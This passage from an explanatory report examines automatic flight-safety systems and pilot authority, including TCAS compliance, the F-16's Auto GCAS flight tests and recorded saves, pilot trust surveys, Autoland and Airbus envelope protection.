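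Both results can be true because one is the share of pilots who comply fully and the other is the share of time spent in compliance. If ten pilots each fly a 30-second RA by hand and are out of compliance for one second, none complies fully, but they are in compliance for 97 percent of the time. If the autopilot flies the RA instead, and nine pilots leave it alone while the tenth disconnects it at once and flies the wrong way throughout, full compliance rises from zero to 90 percent but time in compliance falls from 97 to 90 percent. An automatic system can remove many small errors and leave a few large ones, which may matter more for safety.

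Pilots are probably more prone to large errors in a crossing climb, because the command to fly towards the altitude of an aircraft above them can easily look like a mistake. IFALPA puts crossing RAs at less than 2 percent of all RAs, and SKYbrary's survey found that only about 30 percent of training sessions included them.

Later papers fit this explanation. *Can we automate compliance to Collision Avoidance resolution advisories?* (Pritchett, 2014) describes an earlier simulation in which pilots let the automation fly the RA in 83 percent of runs. When they disconnected it, they had generally received confusing RA guidance and conflicting instructions from the controller. *Attempting to automate compliance to aircraft collision avoidance advisories* (2016) reports that automatic execution appeared to improve compliance overall, but that pilots disengaged it in some of the same situations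 where pilots flying by hand had failed to comply.

An autopilot with an override can compensate for slow reactions and inattention, but it helps much less when the pilot thinks the command is wrong. Judging by the radar data, it would still be a large improvement, since weak responses were about three times as common as missing and opposite responses combined. The remaining cases might need better training, or displays that show why a crossing manoeuvre is safe. Removing the override would force pilots who disagree with the command to comply, but it would also stop a crew from rejecting a false RA.

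The automatic response also in effect erased the pilots' autopilot settings, so after the conflict they had trouble remembering which modes they had been using and which speed or altitude the controller had asked for. The mode the autopilot selected afterwards was not always suitable for returning to the clearance. In busy airspace, a mistake at this point could lead to another conflict.

### Preventing advisories that nobody needs

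Commands to level off often occur when no one has made a mistake. Botargues writes in *The Airbus TCAS Alert Prevention (TCAP)* that they occur while the crew is doing everything correctly. High vertical speed triggers them, so ICAO recommends that pilots reduce it as they approach the cleared altitude. IFALPA and IFATCA suggest no more than 1,500 feet per minute in the last 1,000 feet, and advise controllers not to make crews hold a high rate up to the new level.

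Airbus' TCAS Alert Prevention function, or TCAP, does this automatically. If a traffic advisory comes when the aircraft has almost reached its selected altitude, the autopilot starts levelling off earlier and at a lower vertical speed. If the autopilot has already started levelling off, it slows the climb or descent further. This keeps the predicted time to collision long enough that TCAS does not issue an RA. According to *Softening Level-Offs* (Rosenkrans, 2011), Airbus designed the software to eliminate the most common cause of RAs. It is now standard on new Airbus aircraft, including A320s built since early 2021, and some operators can add it to older ones.

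TCAP takes no decision away from the pilot, who had already chosen the altitude. It adjusts the flight path so that TCAS can project it correctly with its simple method. In terms of the earlier inequality, this reduces the number of false alarms without changing who acts on them.

If TCAP works, it will also make the compliance figures look worse. If it removed every command to level off from the radar data and changed nothing else, the share of RAs that crews followed under Method B would fall from 55 to about 31 percent, even though pilots flew no differently. The figure would fall because only the "climb" and "descend" commands, which crews followed less often, would remain.

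## Flight tests: how automatic ground collision avoidance earned control of the aircraft

Controlled flight into terrain caused 34 US Air Force F-16 accidents and killed 24 people between 1992 and 2004, according to *Keeping the warfighter safe* (Fabara, 2012). Air Force Materiel Command has put the toll since the F-16 entered service in 1979 at 87 aircraft and 69 lives. Such crashes account for 26 percent of F-16 losses but 75 percent of F-16 pilot deaths, probably because pilots who do not realise they are about to hit the ground do not eject.

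These numbers alone were not enough to win support for automation. Engineers had a working system in the early 1990s, but the programme stopped. According to Shapiro's *Point of Recovery*, Colonel Pete Mapes, a physician and pilot, reviewed it in 2003 and found that the earlier accident study had counted crashes but not hours flown, so nobody could compare accident rates. Mapes added the flying hours and concluded that most deaths in fighter and attack aircraft occurred because pilots reacted too slowly to avoid the ground or could not react at all, rather than because of combat or mechanical failure. He then lobbied for the system, promising savings of $65 for every dollar spent, though a 2009 NASA briefing put the return at 23 to 1.

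### Why warnings were not enough

The Air Force had already tried warning its pilots. Amy Burns, who managed the programme at the research laboratory, told Air Force Magazine that the F-16 had received six different manual warning systems with no change in its accident rate per flight hour. This is only a before-and-after comparison, but bad luck is unlikely to explain six attempts without a visible effect.

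Hard turns can drain the blood from a pilot's brain. *Nuisance-free Ground Collision Avoidance Design with Adaptive Exponential Control Barrier Functions* (Altunkaya and Özkol, 2025) cites research that puts the total incapacitation afterwards at 28 seconds. A disoriented pilot may hear the warning but pull back on the stick while upside down, which points the aircraft at the ground. A pilot staring at a target can recover only if they notice the warning in time.

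A warning also has to come early enough for the pilot to react, and at that point many pilots are about to pull up anyway. They learn to ignore such warnings or switch them off. Automatic recovery avoids this problem because it can wait longer.

### Predicting the recovery

Auto GCAS continuously calculates the path the aircraft would follow if a recovery began now. It gets the aircraft's position from satellite and inertial navigation and compares it with a digital terrain map that the pilot loads before take-off. Skoog, the NASA manager of the tests, describes the method in the 2009 briefing *Flight Testing ACAT/FRRP*. The computer scans an area of the map around the predicted path, sorts the terrain points by distance and keeps the highest one in each distance band, which reduces the terrain to a two-dimensional profile.

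The computer then predicts the recovery in three phases: the delay before the aircraft responds, the roll and pull-up, and the climb that follows. The prediction accounts for the aircraft's weight, the weapons it is carrying and the available thrust. Safety margins allow for errors in navigation, the map and the prediction. When the predicted path touches the terrain profile, the autopilot starts the roll and 5 g pull-up. It returns control to the pilot once the aircraft is clear.

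An Aviation Week reporter who flew in a test aircraft in 1998 described the manoeuvre in *Ground Collision Avoidance System*. In the last five seconds before the manoeuvre, two chevrons moved together on the head-up display, which projects flight data into the pilot's forward view. When they touched, the aircraft rolled at up to 180 degrees per second. If it was upside down, the autopilot first pushed the nose towards the sky, throwing the occupants against their straps. In one recovery, a data cartridge heavier than a videotape broke through the cover of its case and hit the canopy.

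The F-16 has only this one automatic recovery manoeuvre. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) explains that engineers can verify a fixed manoeuvre in advance and pilots can easily understand it. It also matches what pilots learn in training. A computer could often find a better escape route by calculating one for each situation, but such routes would be harder to test and more surprising to the pilot.

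### What two seconds cost

In one of the 1998 demonstrations, the test pilot imitated someone who had passed out in a hard turn. The aircraft was 55 degrees nose-down at 530 knots, or 895 feet per second, when Auto GCAS acted. If it was flying in the direction its nose pointed, it was losing about 730 feet of height every second. (The reporter gives 900 feet per second, which is close to the speed along the flight path.)

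At a constant speed *V*, with a pull of *n* times the force of gravity, the height lost while pulling out of a dive at angle γ is

height lost = (*V*² / *g*) × ln[(*n* − cos γ) / (*n* − 1)],

where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity. For this dive and a pull of 5 g, the result is about 2,520 feet. Allowing one second for the roll and for the pull to build up, the totals are:

| Height lost (feet) | Recovery starts at once | Recovery starts two seconds later |
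|---|---|---|
| Before the recovery | 0 | 1,470 |
| Roll and start of the pull | 730 | 730 |
| Pull-up at 5 g | 2,520 | 2,520 |
| **Total** | **3,250** | **4,720** |

The real aircraft lost roughly 3,600 feet, if the ground below was as high as the nearby dry lake. It levelled out 280 feet above the artificial floor that the crew had set 6,000 feet up for safety. A two-second delay would have taken it about 1,200 feet below that floor. At the same rate of descent, a pilot incapacitated for 28 seconds would lose about 20,000 feet. In practice a delay would lose even more height, because a dive with nobody flying tends to get steeper and faster.

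### Three requirements, in order

The designers gave Auto GCAS three requirements, in order of priority: do no harm, do not impede the mission, and prevent collisions. The first meant that the system must not make the aircraft uncontrollable, exceed the limits of the airframe or the pilot, or put either in danger. The second meant that a pilot must be able to fly low, attack ground targets and fly in close formation without interference.

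The order makes sense because aircraft fly normally far more often than they are about to crash, so a fault that harms normal flights has many more opportunities to do damage. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a failed navigation unit that leads the system to roll the aircraft upside down and pull it into the ground. To prevent this, monitoring software blocks the automatic recovery if a component that the recovery depends on has failed. The recovery is also unavailable during landing and aerial refuelling, when the aircraft is flying too slowly, and when its angle of attack is very high. These exclusions give up some protection to avoid causing an accident.

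*Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System design, integration, & flight test* (Whitcomb, Processor and colleagues, 2011) also puts preventing nuisances ahead of recovering the aircraft. One pilot told researchers that a single false recovery would probably make pilots switch the system off. Suppose one design would prevent 98 percent of crashes when switched on, but annoys pilots so much that half of them turn it off, so it prevents only 49 percent. A more cautious design that prevents 80 percent would save far more people if everyone left it on. In the earlier inequality, the harm from an unneeded manoeuvre would therefore have to include the protection pilots lose if they then switch the system off.

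### Measuring when a pilot would pull up

The requirement "do not impede" is too vague to test. Earlier efforts had defined a nuisance by height above the ground, but 500 feet is comfortable in level flight and too low to recover from a steep dive. The Auto GCAS team instead measured available reaction time, which is how long the recovery can wait before the aircraft's best pull-up would only just clear the ground.

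In a 1995 study, pilots flew toward the ground at different speeds, dive angles and bank angles, and started a recovery when they reached the limit of their comfort. After each run they rated the timing and their anxiety, which helped the researchers identify runs where the pilot had pulled up sooner or later than intended. Lyons, Ho and colleagues (2015), in *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System*, call the resulting margin the "nuisance budget". The researchers set it at 1.5 seconds, so an automatic recovery that begins with less than 1.5 seconds available does not count as a nuisance.

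According to Burns, the designers went further and had the system act with between 0.25 and 0.8 seconds left. In the 55-degree dive, a pilot who recovered with 1.5 seconds left would clear the ground by about 1,100 feet, while Auto GCAS would clear it by about 180 to 590 feet. In a 10-degree dive at the same speed, the pilot would clear it by about 230 feet and Auto GCAS would clear it by about 40 to 120 feet. A single time limit therefore works for both dives, which no single height limit could do.

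The recovery also has to be aggressive, because a gentler one would have to start sooner, when the pilot might still be planning a sharper recovery. Altunkaya and Özkol express this mathematically by defining a nuisance-free recovery as one in which the aircraft comes exactly as close to the ground as the safety buffer allows, with at least one control command at its permitted maximum until the closest point.

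This standard largely avoids the usual conflict between human and machine authority. Auto GCAS acts after the point where an alert pilot would normally have pulled up, so a pilot who is still diving has probably not noticed the danger or cannot respond to it. There will be exceptions, because people's comfort limits vary. In one 1998 run at a mountain, the test pilot thought he could have waited perhaps two seconds longer, but the reporter could not have tolerated any more delay. For very low flying, pilots can select a "min" mode, which has smaller safety buffers than the normal "norm" mode and so gives less protection.

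### The test programmes

Over 22 years, more than 40 pilots evaluated automatic ground and air collision avoidance on a single research F-16, and the aircraft made over 2,500 automatic recoveries. According to Skoog's briefing, the system saved the test aircraft in 1995.

The American and Swedish air forces, with NASA, Lockheed Martin and Saab, tested automatic ground collision avoidance in 1998 over 29 flights and more than 350 manoeuvres. The crews re-created fatal accidents, including one in which a pilot wearing night-vision goggles lost track of the horizon. They also flew about 200 feet above the desert at 520 to 560 knots, rolling upside down to pull over ridges, and the system made no nuisance activations on the flight that carried a reporter. However, it lost its radar height measurement when the aircraft was inverted and had to rely on inertial data, and its processors had trouble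 as the aircraft approached 800 knots.

A second programme, run by NASA, the Air Force Research Laboratory, Lockheed Martin and the Air Force Flight Test Center, prepared the system for production. Its test plan covered speeds from 200 knots to the aircraft's maximum, dives of up to 90 degrees, and upright and inverted flight. Engineers simulated every run first. The initial runs left at least four seconds of available reaction time. For the re-created accidents over smooth ground, crews then reduced this to three, two and finally 1.5 seconds, stopping earlier if they became uncomfortable. Staff in a control room monitored altitude, speed, dive and bank and could call an abort. The pilot could then squeeze the gun trigger to start a recovery at once.

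The last of the 103 flights, in 2010, crossed Death Valley and the canyons of the Sierra Nevada low enough to kick up dirt, and a Lockheed engineer on board reported no nuisance activations. Wright-Patterson Air Force Base's *AFRL concludes Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance flight testing* (2010) gives a total of 141 flight hours and more than 1,600 automatic recoveries. Shapiro counts 1,670 recoveries in the programme "without a single failure".

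That phrase makes the system sound more finished than it was. DefenceTalk's *Partnership refines, integrates life-saving auto collision avoidance technology* (2012) quotes an Air Force engineer who said the team had since adjusted the trajectory predictions, recoveries, altitude buffers and pilot controls to protect pilots in more situations and reduce the potential for nuisances. The changes were minor, but they mean the 2010 version could still be improved in both respects. None of these accounts gives a nuisance rate per flight hour, which would be the most useful number for judging the second requirement.

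### How a pilot can stop it

At first the test team let pilots overpower the autopilot at any time because pilots insisted on having final authority, but flight tests changed their minds. Skoog told the reporter that even a slight 0.3-second push in the wrong direction could make the aircraft lose hundreds of feet of altitude. In the 55-degree dive, just interrupting the recovery for 0.3 seconds would lose about 220 feet, more than the whole margin if the system had acted with 0.25 seconds left.

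The team therefore stopped the pilot from steering in roll and yaw during a recovery. The pilot could still pull harder, up to the limit on angle of attack, and could cancel the recovery by pressing a paddle switch at the base of the control stick or pushing the stick with 19 pounds of force. This is a sensible compromise because it ignores steering inputs from a half-conscious pilot slumped on the stick but lets a pilot who may have good reason to cancel the recovery do so. In the production version, the pilot can also cancel a recovery at any time or switch the system off beforehand. A disoriented but conscious pilot can start a recovery manually.

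In clear daylight and well above the ground, where cancelling matters least, a pilot can easily see that a recovery is unnecessary and stop it. LeClair, Stone and Winiecki (2024) point out in *14 CFR Part 23 Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System Certification Roadmap* that a pilot in cloud would first have to check other instruments to tell whether the system was wrong. A pilot who mistakenly cancels a correct recovery has less than a second to reconsider.

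*Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (Singletary, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer method that blends the pilot's command with a safe backup command. The backup's weight, λ, rises from 0 (full pilot control) to 1 (full backup control) as the aircraft approaches a limit. In 14 scenarios over five flights, a modified F-16 stayed within limits on g, altitude and location even when the pilot deliberately tried to break them. This is promising for fixed boundaries, but 14 successes are still compatible with a true failure rate of almost 20 percent. Near terrain, a system that blends commands gradually also has to begin interfering earlier than one that waits and then pulls at full strength, and the tests did not measure this drawback.

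### Where the 98 percent comes from

The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* states that the system can prevent 98 percent of F-16 deaths from controlled flight into terrain. Lyons and colleagues say more cautiously that designers meant Auto GCAS to prevent up to 98 percent of historical incidents. Air Force Materiel Command had also described a 98 percent reduction as an aim before the system entered service.

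The 98 percent figure therefore began as a design target based on past accidents. The flight tests support it by showing that the system could recover from typical accident profiles, but they did not measure it. Preventing 98 percent of the 34 accidents between 1992 and 2004 would leave less than one. Whether so few would remain depends on judgements about a few unusual crashes, such as whether the landing gear was down or the aircraft was too slow to recover. The figure also assumes that every pilot has the system switched on.

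### What the flights could not show

If a system makes *n* independent recoveries without a failure, its failure rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at 95 percent confidence. For 1,670 recoveries that is about 0.2 percent, which is excellent for an aircraft that would otherwise crash. But the tests put a much looser limit on how often Auto GCAS might act when it should not. Even if it made no such error in the 141 hours, the rate could be as high as about one every 47 hours.

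LeClair and colleagues, some of whom tested Auto GCAS on the F-16 and F-35, propose limits for a version on light civil aircraft. An erroneous activation that creates a risk of collision should happen no more than once in 100,000 flight hours en route, or once in 10,000 hours near airports. Demonstrating the stricter limit by flying alone would take about 300,000 hours without an error. They conclude that engineers need to run very large numbers of randomised computer simulations as well as flight and simulator tests. Altunkaya and Özkol did this on a small scale for their own design, which avoided the ground in 849 of 850 simulated dives, although a simulation can reveal only the errors that its model of the aircraft and terrain allows.

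Flight tests still reveal faults that nobody thought to simulate. LeClair and colleagues tested an experimental civil system for 61 hours and found critical deficiencies in its software, although nuisance activations were rare.

Safety precautions also limited what the F-16 tests could demonstrate. In the 1998 demonstrations, crews often dived at an artificial floor hundreds or thousands of feet above the real ground. This tested the prediction and the manoeuvre well, but was a less demanding test of the terrain map's accuracy. Most of the flying took place in and around the California desert, so it could not reveal map errors elsewhere.

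The tests also could not show how pilots would behave once they were used to the protection. The 98 percent estimate assumes that they fly as they did before. Lyons and colleagues warn that pilots who trust Auto GCAS too much might fly more aggressively, using the chevrons to judge how much lower they can go.

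## Service record: what automatic recoveries have saved and what pilots say

Auto GCAS entered service on the F-16 in late 2014 and on the F-35 in 2019. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* credits it with saving 12 F-16s and 13 pilots, because one of the aircraft had two people on board. The newest public statement is from December 2026. NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026) reports that the head of Lockheed Martin's Israeli business announced a contract to install the system on Israel's F-16s and said it had saved at least 13 pilots and 12 aircraft. An undated Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL) page gives 11 aircraft and 12 pilots, which is probably an older count.

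The number of aircraft saved rose from four in May 2016 to nine in January 2020 and ten in July 2020, but only two more were added in the following six years. At the earlier pace, there would have been about 11 more, and the probability of two or fewer by chance would be about 1 in 800. Either the published count is out of date, or equipped F-16s now need saving less often, perhaps because they fly less.

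### The Arizona recovery

On 5 May 2016 a student from an allied air force was practising air combat with his instructor, Major Luke O'Sullivan. They were flying separate F-16s from an Arizona Air National Guard squadron. The student rolled into a turn of more than 8 g with the afterburner lit. As he recalls in Thuloweit, in *Testers at Edwards meet with Auto GCAS survivor*, his vision usually narrowed gradually under g, but that day he had no warning before he passed out. Jaros (2016), in *In the Seat With AGCAS*, quotes data on what followed:

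| Time | Altitude (feet) | Speed (knots) | Event |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 17,000 | not given | The student loses consciousness |
| About 22 seconds later | 12,320 | 587 | Nose almost 50 degrees down; O'Sullivan calls "recover" |
| 2 seconds later | 10,800 | 613 | Dive of 55 degrees; second call |
| Just under 2 seconds later | 8,760 | 652 | Third call; Auto GCAS starts the recovery |

The aircraft fell about 900 feet per second during the four seconds covered by the three calls. Shapiro gives its lowest altitude as just under 4,400 feet, so it lost roughly another 4,400 feet during the recovery.

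The student woke up hearing "recover", was confused for about a second, then saw the ground and pulled. Auto GCAS had already begun the recovery, and his pull added to it. If he had woken at the same moment without the system, the aircraft would have lost another 900 feet during that second of confusion, before he began to recover. O'Sullivan could not tell at first whether the student or the system had righted the aircraft. They worked it out after landing from the head-up display video.

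### How the Air Force confirms a save

Investigators have to judge what the pilot would have done without the system before they can credit it with a save. A spokesman for the Air Force Safety Center, quoted by Asia Times, said a review could take up to three months and used all available data on the incident.

Auto GCAS recovered two aircraft over Nevada in 2020 after their pilots fainted in hard turns, one at 15,800 feet and the other at 17,000. It acted at about 2,600 and 4,000 feet above the ground, respectively. Both pilots woke during the pull-up and helped with it. The Safety Center told Popular Science that the pilots' own actions would have come too late (*Two fighter pilots passed out over Nevada last year*).

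The F-22, another Lockheed Martin fighter, has a simpler version of the system. Popular Science's *How software saved a stealth fighter jet—and its pilot—from crashing in Alaska* describes three incidents that the Safety Center counts as saves. Lockheed Martin counts only one of them, in Alaska in June 2020, when a disoriented pilot had rolled the aircraft to 135 degrees of bank.

In the 2016 incident, the pilot was descending towards the Gulf of Mexico at 9,400 feet per minute without realising it. An alert sounded at 1,540 feet, and the pilot recovered by hand at 1,430. The alert may well have prevented a crash, but this is evidence for the value of a good warning rather than of automatic recovery.

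In 2021 an F-22 pilot looking for another aircraft dived towards the Pacific at about 800 miles per hour, 42 degrees nose-down. Auto GCAS took over at 4,520 feet, and the aircraft levelled out at 1,730. It had been losing nearly 800 feet per second, so the recovery could have begun about two seconds later and still cleared the water. The pilot might have noticed in time. The F-22 system protects a fixed minimum altitude that the pilot sets, so it can intervene earlier than the F-16 version, which follows the terrain and waits until the last moment. Earlier intervention makes it harder to be sure that the aircraft would otherwise have crashed.

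Lockheed Martin said it was following a Defense Department analysis, and that the F-22 had recorded too little data for the company's usual checks. The company had a commercial reason to prefer the higher number, so its caution about the F-22 makes the F-16 count somewhat more believable.

Some pilots who faint recover without Auto GCAS. In December 2025 a Taiwanese pilot lost consciousness in an F-16 that lacked the system, and the aircraft fell from 20,000 to 6,000 feet, according to NOWnews' *F16V失事2／F-16保命「防撞地系統」是什麼* (2026). He woke after repeated calls from his wingman and landed safely. If Auto GCAS had activated just before he woke, investigators would have had to work out whether he needed it.

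### Saves, activations and crash rates

Only a small fraction of Auto GCAS activations are confirmed saves. *Trust Research in AFRL* (Lyons, 2021) reports that about 34 percent of F-16 pilots in the third year of a study had experienced an activation. That is about 26 pilots, based on that year's 77 survey responses. By January 2020, the Air Force had credited the system with saving only ten people in the entire fleet. Some of the other activations were nuisances, and others may have prevented crashes that nobody could confirm.

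Jaros quotes a test-squadron pilot whose unit had three nuisance activations in 1,000 flight hours. This is the best available figure for the nuisance rate, and it is consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 0.6 to 9 per 1,000 hours. If 600 F-16s each flew 200 hours a year with three nuisance activations per 1,000 hours, they would have 360 a year, against one or two saves, so only about 0.4 percent of recoveries would be necessary. Machine priority could still be worthwhile. If the earlier inequality counts a crash as 1,000 units of harm and assumes the pilot would certainly not have recovered alone, machine priority is worthwhile as long as an unneeded recovery does less than about 4 units of harm. A spoiled training run probably does far less than 1/250 of the harm of losing an F-16 and its pilot.

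Showing that crash rates fell is harder. The Air Force Safety Center's *USAF Aviation Class A Summary* (2026) puts the Air Force's yearly rate of destroyed aircraft between 0.42 and 1.48 per 100,000 flight hours from 2016 to 2026. But this rate covers all types of aircraft and all causes, so a change in F-16 ground collisions would barely show. A proper test would compare ground collisions per flight hour in equipped and unequipped F-16s, counting only the hours when the system was on.

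In 2016 the Air Force expected Auto GCAS to save 10 lives and more than 14 aircraft over the F-16's remaining service life. It has already saved more than 10 lives, but not yet that many aircraft. Kevin Price, a former F-16 pilot at the laboratory, told AFRL that the system had "essentially solved the issue of ground collisions" on the newer F-16s. The number of saves is consistent with that claim, but it does not include the crashes that still happened.

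Lockheed Martin's total includes no F-35s, but this is little evidence either way about how well the system works on them. The F-35 programme office expected the system to prevent just over 26 ground collisions over the life of a fleet of more than 3,200 aircraft. Over several decades, that is less than one a year, even with the whole fleet flying.

### Crashes it did not prevent

Most of the known cases involve aircraft without the system. Jaros names seven F-16 pilots, killed between 1998 and 2013, whom it could have saved. One of them, Captain George Houghton, was wearing night-vision goggles during a normal night attack dive over Utah in 2009 and did not pull up in time. Auto GCAS took longer to reach older F-16s because their flight controls were analogue. Lockheed Martin expected to equip the first of these in 2020, but the Safety Center later gave early 2022 as the date for more than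 300 of them.

Taiwan has had the same difficulty. Its air force asked for Auto GCAS after an F-16 hit a mountain in 2018, and lost two more pilots after they fainted, one in 2020 and one in 2022. Another F-16, which still lacked the system, crashed into the sea in January 2026. The defence minister then promised that installation would begin by the end of the year and finish by the end of 2027. A former F-16 instructor warned against blaming the latest crash on the missing system, because Auto GCAS depends on the aircraft's mission computer and could not have worked if that had failed.

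Pilots can also switch Auto GCAS off. In the first year of Lyons's study, some units flew with it off altogether, and others turned it off for formation flights. In 2018 a member of the Thunderbirds display team fainted under high g-forces in training and died, which is the kind of accident the system is meant to prevent. The accident is evidence against the system only if it was on and able to act.

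### How pilots came to trust it

Pilots did not welcome Auto GCAS. ASASI's *Distrust of Automation* (2021) says it met "fierce resistance" from them despite its potential to save lives.

Researchers started with test pilots. *Influence of Cultural, Organizational, and Automation Capability on Human Automation Trust*, by Koltai, Ho and colleagues, is a case study of them. Lyons and colleagues interviewed 15 at Edwards Air Force Base, for 20 to 60 minutes each, and looked for common themes. These pilots cared most that the system avoided false alarms. They also valued its reliability in tests, the chevrons that showed when it was about to act, and a recovery manoeuvre that matched their own training. But test pilots had seen it work many times, unlike the squadrons that would receive it.

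From 2015 to 2018 Lyons and his colleagues therefore studied about 500 F-16 pilots in operational units, using surveys and interviews:

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survey responses | 142 | 100 | 77 |
| Interviews | 168 | 131 | 103 |
| Activation rate | about 10% | around 20% | about 34% |
| Trust | Variable, moderate at best | Moderate to high | Very high |

In the first year many pilots knew little about Auto-GCAS, and early errors made them uncertain. Ho, Sadler and colleagues (2017), in *A Longitudinal Field Study of Auto-GCAS Acceptance and Trust*, found that pilots kept more trust in the system when they blamed an error on faulty hardware. Pilots who saw large benefits in the system also trusted it more. Activations did not damage its reputation, which surprised the researchers.

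The turning point in pilots' opinion was the video of the Arizona save, which by the third year had become "kind of legendary" among F-16 pilots, in Lyons's words. Pilots had also become familiar with the recovery because their training now included starting it themselves. A new kind of nuisance activation worried them in the second year, but by the third they understood it and knew a fix was coming.

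Jaros collected similar opinions in 2016. He had yet to meet an F-16 pilot who disliked the system. One test pilot told him that unnecessary activations in formation or in steep dives were few and easy to cancel. Others complained about strafing, which may trigger a recovery if the pilot attacks too slowly and at too shallow an angle, or too fast and too steeply.

These accounts are good evidence about nuisances, because a conscious pilot knows whether they were about to pull up. They also show things that flight data would not, such as why a squadron switches the system off. They are weak evidence about how many lives the system saves, because pilots who fainted cannot say what would have happened next and those who died cannot be surveyed. One dramatic video can greatly increase trust but adds only one case to the statistics. The number of survey responses also fell by almost half, so some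 of the apparent rise in trust could come from sceptics dropping out. The research came partly from the laboratory that had helped develop the system, though the researchers did report pilots' complaints and pass them on to the engineers.

One worry is that protection might change how pilots fly. In their interviews, Ho and colleagues found that the chevrons could affect flying in operations, and by the third year pilots had made them part of strafing practice. Pilots may be using the chevrons only as an extra warning to break off, or they may be pressing attacks further than before.

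### Collisions between fighters

Auto GCAS does not prevent mid-air collisions, which AFRL says account for about 24 percent of F-16 losses, historically about one aircraft a year. AFRL and Lockheed Martin developed the Automatic Air Collision Avoidance System (Auto ACAS) to prevent these collisions. Together, the two systems form the Automatic Integrated Collision Avoidance System (Auto ICAS), which also keeps an aircraft from flying into the ground while avoiding another.

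Like TCAS, Auto ICAS depends on aircraft exchanging information. But fighters in a practice dogfight fly so close together that training would be impossible if the system gave commands as early as TCAS does. Auto ICAS therefore acts only at the last instant and moves the controls itself. To do this safely, it needs frequent, accurate reports of the other aircraft's position and movement.

Flight tests in 2017 succeeded, but the test aircraft used a data link that was unsuitable for service. Amy Burns, the programme manager, said that Auto ICAS lacked only a fast, encrypted link. AFRL planned F-35 tests with the United Kingdom for summer 2022 and expected still to need a suitable link afterwards. The Defense Department projected that Auto ICAS would save 18 aircraft and eight pilots across the F-16 and F-35 fleets by 2040.

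Weber's *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS* (2024) still describes Auto ICAS as a system the team has developed and does not call it operational. The U.S. Air Force's *Airmen work on the life-saving automatic ground collision avoidance system* (2026) describes an expansion and upgrade of Auto GCAS on the F-16. So as of 2026, Auto ICAS appears to have been tested but not to have reached the squadrons.

### Why airliners only warn

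Airliners also have systems that compare their predicted path with a terrain map, but these only sound a "pull up" warning and leave the manoeuvre to the crew. The Air Force's case for automatic recovery is weaker for airliners. An airliner has two pilots and does not turn hard enough to make them black out, so a warning usually reaches someone who can act on it. Passengers may not be wearing seat belts, so a sudden automatic manoeuvre could injure them. Airliners also approach the ground on every flight, sometimes between mountains, and interference with satellite navigation has caused false terrain warnings.

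An airliner also has to start its recovery earlier than a fighter. Suppose it is flying at 250 knots towards a ridge and must gain 2,000 feet to clear it. At a climb rate of 4,000 feet per minute, this takes 30 seconds and about two nautical miles. Automation would have to take control 30 seconds before impact, when an alert crew might already be planning a turn.

The attacks of September 2001 raised a different problem, since the person at the controls might want to crash. Edward Lee, an engineer at the University of California, Berkeley, proposed "soft walls", in which the flight controls would steer an airliner away from prohibited zones whose boundaries were stored on board. Despite the name, pilots could not override the walls. Pilots objected that an emergency might force them into a prohibited zone. Lee replied that mountains already restrict where a pilot can go in an emergency, and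 that the pilot would keep as much control as possible outside the zone. Airlines did not adopt soft walls, the automatic pull-up that Honeywell tested for pilots who ignored terrain warnings, or the autopilot that Boeing patented in 2006, which nobody on board could disconnect.

The question came up again after March 2015, when the co-pilot of a Germanwings A320 locked the captain out of the cockpit and set the autopilot to descend into the French Alps, killing all 150 people on board. The head of Germany's air traffic control organisation suggested that controllers might one day take over an aircraft remotely. Pilots objected that hackers could misuse such a link. European regulators instead recommended keeping two people in the cockpit at all times and improving pilots' medical and psychological checks.

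An automatic pull-up that worked entirely on board would answer the objection about hacking, but designers would still have to decide whether pilots could override it. An override that let a crew stop a false recovery caused by a bad map or position would also let a suicidal pilot stop a necessary one. The Air Force could allow an override because the pilots it was trying to save were unconscious or unaware of the danger, and would have wanted the help.

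### Landing for a pilot who does not respond

Garmin's Autoland, which the FAA first certified in 2020 for a small Piper aircraft, is for emergencies in which the pilot cannot fly. A passenger can start it with a button, or it can start itself if the pilot stops responding. It selects an airport, taking account of weather, fuel and runway length. It then broadcasts its plan by radio, lands and stops the engine. A pilot who recovers can disconnect it. Unlike Auto GCAS, it controls the aircraft for many minutes, but it has more time to confirm that nobody is flying.

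Garmin confirmed that Autoland's first complete use in an emergency was on 20 December 2025, when a Beechcraft King Air landed itself near Denver. Early reports suggested that the pilot had been incapacitated. The operator later said that Autoland had engaged automatically after the cabin lost pressure, and that the two pilots had put on oxygen masks and decided to leave it in control. By that account, they were conscious throughout and could have landed the aircraft themselves.

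## Comparing hard and soft limits: flight trials, accident rates and cases

Auto GCAS and Autoland are for pilots who have stopped flying the aircraft effectively. Envelope protection also restrains pilots who are flying deliberately and might have a good reason to exceed a limit. Airbus and Boeing both build fly-by-wire airliners, but they have taken opposite positions on whether pilots should be able to exceed those limits.

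### What an Airbus pilot commands

On an aircraft with conventional controls, pulling back on the column moves the elevator by a certain amount, and how sharply the nose rises depends on the speed. An Airbus pilot has a small sidestick instead. In normal law, the control rules that apply when the systems are working, moving the stick forward or back mainly commands a load factor. Load factor is the wing's lift divided by the aircraft's weight, or 1 g in steady level flight. The computers move the elevator as far as needed to produce that load factor. Moving the stick sideways commands a roll rate, and when the pilot lets go, the aircraft keeps its bank angle.

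*Pilot Authority and Aircraft Protections* (Rogers, 1999) gives the limits for the A330. Rogers was an A320 captain writing for the Air Line Pilots Association, a North American pilots' union.

| Quantity | Limit on the A330 in normal law |
|---|---|
| Load factor, flaps in | −1 g to 2.5 g |
| Load factor, flaps out | 0 g to 2 g |
| Bank angle | 67 degrees |
| Pitch angle | 30 degrees nose-up, 15 degrees nose-down |
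| Speed with the stick fully forward | 16 knots, or Mach 0.04, above the maximum operating speed |
| Angle of attack | A maximum below the stall |

Lombaerts, Looye and colleagues (2016), in *Design and Piloted Simulator Evaluation of Adaptive Safe Flight Envelope Protection Algorithm*, explain how the stick behaves near these limits. Beyond 33 degrees of bank, the stick's position directly sets the bank angle, so the pilot has to hold the stick over to stay there. Above a threshold angle of attack, pulling back commands an angle of attack instead of a load factor, and pulling all the way back gives the maximum angle. Near the maximum speed, the computers raise the nose and the pilot cannot prevent it.

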